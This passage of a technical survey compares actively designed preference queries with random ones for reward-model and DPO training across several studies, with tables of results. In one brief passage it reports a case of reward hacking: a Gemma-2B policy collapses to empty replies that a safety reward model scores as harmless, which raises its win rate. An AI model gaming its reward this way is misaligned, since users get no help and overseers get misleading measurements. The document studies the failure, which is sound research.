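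Noise can also vary between prompts. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) start from a model that divides the gap by a noise scale that depends on the prompt. Most of their prompts have only one comparison, which isn't enough to determine the scale, so they train five auxiliary models and fit a small network that predicts the scale from the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting policy won 65–68% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, as judged by a reward model. The winning method also used preference strengths and corrected for response length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the noise scale.

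The simplest protection against unreliable labels on near-ties is to require a minimum gap between the two options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* applied this requirement after labelling by keeping only the "much better" answers, which left 291 of 821 judgements. This filter discards most of the data and also biases the estimate. Annotators rarely call the lower-reward option "much better", so removing the hesitant answers makes preferences look more predictable than they are, and the norm of the fitted θ comes out too large.

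Filtering on the predicted gap before labelling avoids both problems. For the same z, a label at a gap of 0.5 carries 6% less information than one on an exact tie, and a label at a gap of 1 carries 21% less. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, a developer who skips pairs with predicted gaps below 0.5 loses little information, provided the pool has other pairs that cover the same directions. If annotators instead choose at random on such pairs, the filter avoids collecting uninformative labels. The filter should apply only to pairs whose predicted gap is precise, because a predicted tie with a large standard error is often easy for annotators to judge and among the most informative pairs in the pool.

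## Whether designed queries beat random ones in experiments

To test a design, an experimenter trains one model on pairs chosen using the design and another on the same number of random pairs, then compares the two models. Small departures from this procedure can make the design look better or worse than it is.

### What a fair comparison needs

The baseline should draw its pairs at random from the same pool as the designed queries. The first n pairs in a file are a random sample only if the file is in random order. Offline training on a fixed dataset is a poor baseline for a method that collects labels during training, because that method benefits from fresh responses as well as from better selection.

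Labels can come from people who answer the chosen queries, from stored human answers, or from a scoring function such as a reward model. A dataset with one stored answer per pair can't supply the 500 labels that a design may assign to a single pair. A scoring function can label any pair, but its labels don't reflect human fatigue or confusion over near-ties, which favours rules that select near-ties.

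Experiments should also compare designed and random queries at the same total budget, including the cost of generating responses. Suppose a human label costs $1 and a response costs $0.001. Generating eight responses instead of two for each of 10,000 prompts then costs as much as 60 labels, and a good design can easily save more labels than that. If a reward model supplies labels for $0.001 each, the extra responses cost as much as 60,000 labels, and spending that money on labels for random queries would probably work better.

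Results also vary between training runs, so each method should be trained several times. If win rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs, three runs per method can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about five points. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 20 runs per method.

Finally, the experimenter must decide what to measure. Accuracy on held-out pairs tests the reward model, but it can miss changes in the policy, as it did in the Chatbot Arena test by Du and colleagues. Win rates test the policy, but they can mislead if the judge also supplied the training labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example in which Gemma-2B was trained with a safety-oriented reward model, and the average length of 16 sampled replies fell from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps. By then the trained model's win rate against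 the original was above 70%, presumably because the reward model scores an empty reply as harmless.

### APO on film reviews and assistant conversations

Das and colleagues tested the practical version of APO, which selects the pairs with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z for labeling in batches. In one test, the model had to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 8,000 reviews and built a pool of 5,000 response pairs. A sentiment classifier replaced annotators and always marked the more positive response as preferred.

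A reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by APO predicted held-out preferences more accurately than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. After reinforcement learning, a policy based on 500 APO labels beat one based on 2,000 random labels 60% of the time, as scored by the classifier.

An eightfold saving is impressive, but sentiment is easy to learn. The labels contain no noise and depend on a single property, which a language model's features probably represent well. A few pairs of very different responses may be enough to find that property's direction in feature space. Human preferences, by contrast, depend on many properties, which annotators weigh differently.

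The other test used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations, with a reward model based on Mistral-7B as the true reward. APO again gave a more accurate reward model than random selection, at budgets of up to 4,000 labels. With 2,000 labels each, the APO policy beat the random-selection policy in 60% of comparisons on 2,000 test prompts, as judged by the same Mistral reward model.

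For this test, Das and colleagues deliberately built a training pool on which, they say, random sampling is more likely to do badly. They grouped about 17,300 pairs by reward gap and drew 8,000, raising the share with gaps below 1 from 43% to 56% and cutting the share with gaps above 3 from 19% to 12.5%. APO doesn't use reward gaps, but near-ties often have short feature differences, so APO probably skipped many of them. The test doesn't show how large APO's advantage would have been with the original mix. The researchers also don't report in the main text how often they repeated either test, so the variation between training runs is unclear.

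### The policy-targeted design on GPT-2 and Pythia

Han and colleagues tested the plug-in version of their trace criterion on IMDb with GPT-2-large. In one task, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the pairs, with the first 175 pairs as the baseline. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 pairs for each prompt, with each prompt's first two responses as the baseline.

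These baselines are probably as good as random ones. The eight responses are independent samples, so taking the first two is equivalent to picking two at random. The first 175 prompts are also a random sample if the 1,000 prompts are in random order.

The experimenters repeated the first task 30 times and the second 80 times, with new responses, a new design and a new training run each time. Few tests that train a language model have this many repeats. In both tasks, the designed data gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence from the reference policy.

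However, the experiment used only 175 labels, too few to cover most directions in GPT-2-large's 1,280-dimensional feature space. The result shows that the criterion can work as a heuristic even when there are too few labels for its large-sample guarantee to apply.

A larger test used Pythia-2.8B and all 160,800 training pairs in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, with their existing human labels. Han and colleagues reduced the features to 128 by PCA and sampled 50% or 60% of the pairs according to the design. The baseline took the same number from the start of the dataset. GPT-4.1 then compared each policy's answers with the dataset's preferred answers on 500 test prompts at three sampling temperatures. The policy trained on the designed sample had the higher win rate at both sample sizes and all three temperatures.

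The baseline uses the first half of the dataset, which may not be a random sample. The dataset combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and if it lists them in blocks, the first half has a different mix from the whole. Any method that samples from the whole dataset, including random selection, would then give a better balance. The test also has no reported repeat training runs. With 500 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 2.2 points.

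The linear theory predicts at most a small gain from designed queries at this budget. If most pairs are close to ties, 80,400 random labels would already estimate a typical reward gap to within about 0.08 in a 128-feature model. If the advantage is real, it probably comes from how the chosen pairs affect DPO training rather than from a more precise θ̂.

### An online test in which random selection won

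Many experiments on language models use simpler rules, which go back to *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* by Muldrew and colleagues (2024). *COACT* by Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) describes three of them.

- The entropy rule samples several responses to each prompt and picks the prompts whose responses have the lowest average log-probability.
- The preference-certainty rule samples two responses to each prompt and picks the prompts where DPO's implicit rewards differ least.
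- The combined rule keeps the highest-entropy prompts, twice as many as the budget allows, and then picks the half with the smallest reward differences.

None of these rules measures how uncertain θ̂ is or which directions earlier labels covered. The entropy score is also a sum over the words of a response, so it favours prompts with long answers.

Oh and colleagues tested a variant that reverses the last step. It keeps high-entropy prompts but then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They compared it with random selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates the responses. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Reward models and GPT-5 models provided the labels and the win rates. They averaged each result over three training runs.

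Counting the higher average win rate in each of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge gives this tally.

| Judge | Active selection higher | Random selection higher |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety-oriented reward model | 3 | 0 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 models | 0 | 6 |

Active selection led in ten comparisons, never by more than 1.4 standard errors, while random selection led in 17, nine of them by more than three standard errors. For example, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85% on harmlessness with random selection and 66% with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but the results support the stronger conclusion that this active selection rule is often worse than random selection.

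This experiment doesn't test D-optimal or G-optimal designs. Its last step resembles largest-margin selection, which did worse than D-optimal selection in Shen and colleagues' benchmark. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active strategy and that diversity-based rules might behave differently.

Active selection seemed to prevent some training failures. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on randomly selected pairs, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point. The standard deviations were about 15 points, so most of each drop probably came from one collapsed run out of three.

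Active selection did not consistently prevent large drops. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with both active and random selection. With the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost more than nine points with active selection but gained one point with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, drops of this size occurred in six with random selection and three with active selection. This is weak evidence that active selection helps, because so few runs collapsed.

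Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, a factor of 20.2. But if a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle, which is probably less than a single human label. The extra time is a serious objection when a reward model supplies labels almost for free, but a minor one when experts supply them.

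### Reasoning problems

Xu and colleagues compared the three rules with random selection on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics problems (WebInstruct). GPT-5 labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds, using the correct answers as a reference. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved after the fourth round.

| Model and problems | Random | Entropy | Preference certainty | Combined | CoAct |
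|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The combined rule beat random selection in five of the six rows. The apparently large differences on WebInstruct are uncertain because that test has only 156 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points. The scores are averages over three sets of generated answers, which doesn't capture variation between training runs.

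CoAct, the paper's own method, did best in every row, but mostly for reasons other than how it selects pairs. It samples eight solutions to each problem and pairs one that reaches the most common answer with one that reaches the least common. It sends 300 pairs per round to GPT-5. Half are the pairs with the least agreement among the solutions, and half are high-agreement pairs from problems unlike those GPT-5 has already confirmed. CoAct then uses its own labels for the other high-agreement pairs and generates new problems to train on. This gives it 865 to 1,792 training pairs per round.

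In an ablation on Llama3-8B that keeps CoAct's selection rule but removes the self-labelled pairs and new problems, accuracy is 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. This is 1.8 points above random selection on GSM8K and 3.9 points above it on WebInstruct, but no better on MATH. It is worse than the combined rule on all three datasets. Most of CoAct's nine-point lead over random selection on GSM8K therefore comes from the additional training data.

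Predicted ties may be more useful here than in ordinary preference labelling. If one solution is right and the other is wrong, an annotator with the answer key can easily tell which is better, even when the model predicts a tie. An information-gain rule favours such pairs. Without an answer key, a predicted tie between two essays may be as hard for the annotator to judge as it is for the model.

### Exploration with uncertainty-aware reward models

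*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction in labels from a method that updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive. The paper continues work on efficient exploration that Dwaracherla and colleagues began publishing in 2024. The reward model includes an epistemic neural network, which represents uncertainty about the reward, and the method uses this uncertainty to look for informative comparisons. With Google's Gemma models, the method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline training on 200,000.

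This tenfold saving is not due to query selection alone. The method also trains on fresh responses and adds a small positive amount to each reinforcement signal, while offline training does neither. Isolating the effect of selection would require a baseline that makes the same online updates with randomly chosen pairs.

Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. This would require the equivalent offline budget to grow slightly faster than the square of the online budget, well beyond the range of the 200,000-label comparison.

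*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) uses uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to compare. Its two new rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It reports results comparable to or better than static baselines with as little as one-sixth of the labels. One-sixth is the best case, and the static baselines do not necessarily choose queries at random.

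This result seems to conflict with that of Oh and colleagues, whose rule also favoured large predicted differences. The reason may be that Melikidze and colleagues account for uncertainty, whereas the rule of Oh and colleagues relies on the policy's current estimate. It may also be that methods such as DPO use each pair both to measure the reward and to train the policy, while optimal design addresses only the measurement. Comparing a clearly good response with a clearly bad one reveals little about θ, but it may still give the policy a useful example to imitate.

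### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because experiments test different rules under the name "active selection", including rules that cover new directions, rules that seek ties and rules that avoid them. Shen and colleagues compared several rules under the same conditions, as did Zhao and Jun, and the choice of rule affected the results. But those experiments trained reward models on fixed datasets or golden rewards. None of them tested a D-optimal design in the online DPO setting where Oh and colleagues found random selection hard to beat.

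Designs have mostly done well when a scoring function supplied the labels, as in the IMDb tests and the benchmark of Shen and colleagues. Results with stored human labels are mixed. The design of Han and colleagues and the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun beat their baselines on the Helpful and Harmless data, but D-optimal selection didn't improve predictions on Chatbot Arena. In the PRISM tests of Liu and colleagues, designs that chose the pairs but not the annotators often did worse than random selection.

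Disagreement between annotators or rewards that are far from linear could explain this pattern. Both explanations are conjecture, because none of these studies ran the same design on the same pairs with both kinds of label. None of them asked people to answer newly designed queries, either. Bıyık and colleagues did so for robots, but did not compare them with random queries.

A design that uses label weights needs a reasonable estimate of θ, so results should probably improve with more labels per feature. The table assumes that Das and colleagues used their models' full hidden states as features.

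| Experiment | Labels | Features | Labels per feature | Designed selection against its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, IMDb | 175 | 1,280 | 0.14 | Better |
| Das and colleagues, IMDb | 250 | 768 | 0.33 | Better |
| Das and colleagues, Helpful and Harmless | 2,000 | 2,048 | 1.0 | Better |
| Liu and colleagues, PRISM, batches of 100 | 5,000 | 3,072 | 1.6 | Worse |
| Han and colleagues, Helpful and Harmless | 80,400 | 128 | 628 | Better |

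The number of labels per feature doesn't explain the results alone, since the one failure had more than three of the successes. The failure was also the only one of these designs to use label weights computed at an estimated θ, while the others used unweighted covariance matrices. Poor weights may have caused the failure, but the datasets and labels also differ, so this comparison doesn't test that explanation.

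Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives models so much knowledge that any reasonable sample of pairs is enough to train them. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that selection matters less for stronger models. They base this on GSM8K, where their methods' results differed much less with Qwen3-4B than with Llama3-8B. But Qwen3-4B solved 88% of those problems before training, which left little room for any method to improve on it.

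On WebInstruct, Qwen3-4B was again the stronger model before training, solving 36% of problems against 8% for Llama3-8B. The combined rule beat random selection by 8.4 points with Qwen3-4B and 5.3 points with Llama3-8B, so room for improvement may matter more than strength. Neither study isolates the effect, which would require repeating the experiment with the same model taken from several stages of training.

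**Diversity of the pool.** Oh and colleagues also argue that responses from the current policy are already varied and relevant, so random pairs cover the important differences. Their explanation agrees with the theory, since no design can save much when g_U/d is close to 1. But they didn't vary the pool or report this ratio, so the explanation is untested. Das and colleagues changed the mix of their pool but didn't run the original mix for comparison.

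**Average and rare prompts.** In theory, designs save far more labels on the worst-covered pairs than on the average pair. Simulations by Kveton and colleagues measured the largest error, and the results favoured their design. The language-model tests average over ordinary prompts, so they could easily miss the main benefit of a design.

If 1% of users' questions are about drug doses, a test with 500 prompts contains about five of them. Losing all five would lower the overall win rate by at most one point, which is less than half its standard error. An experimenter could test a few hundred such questions separately to find out whether designs help on them.
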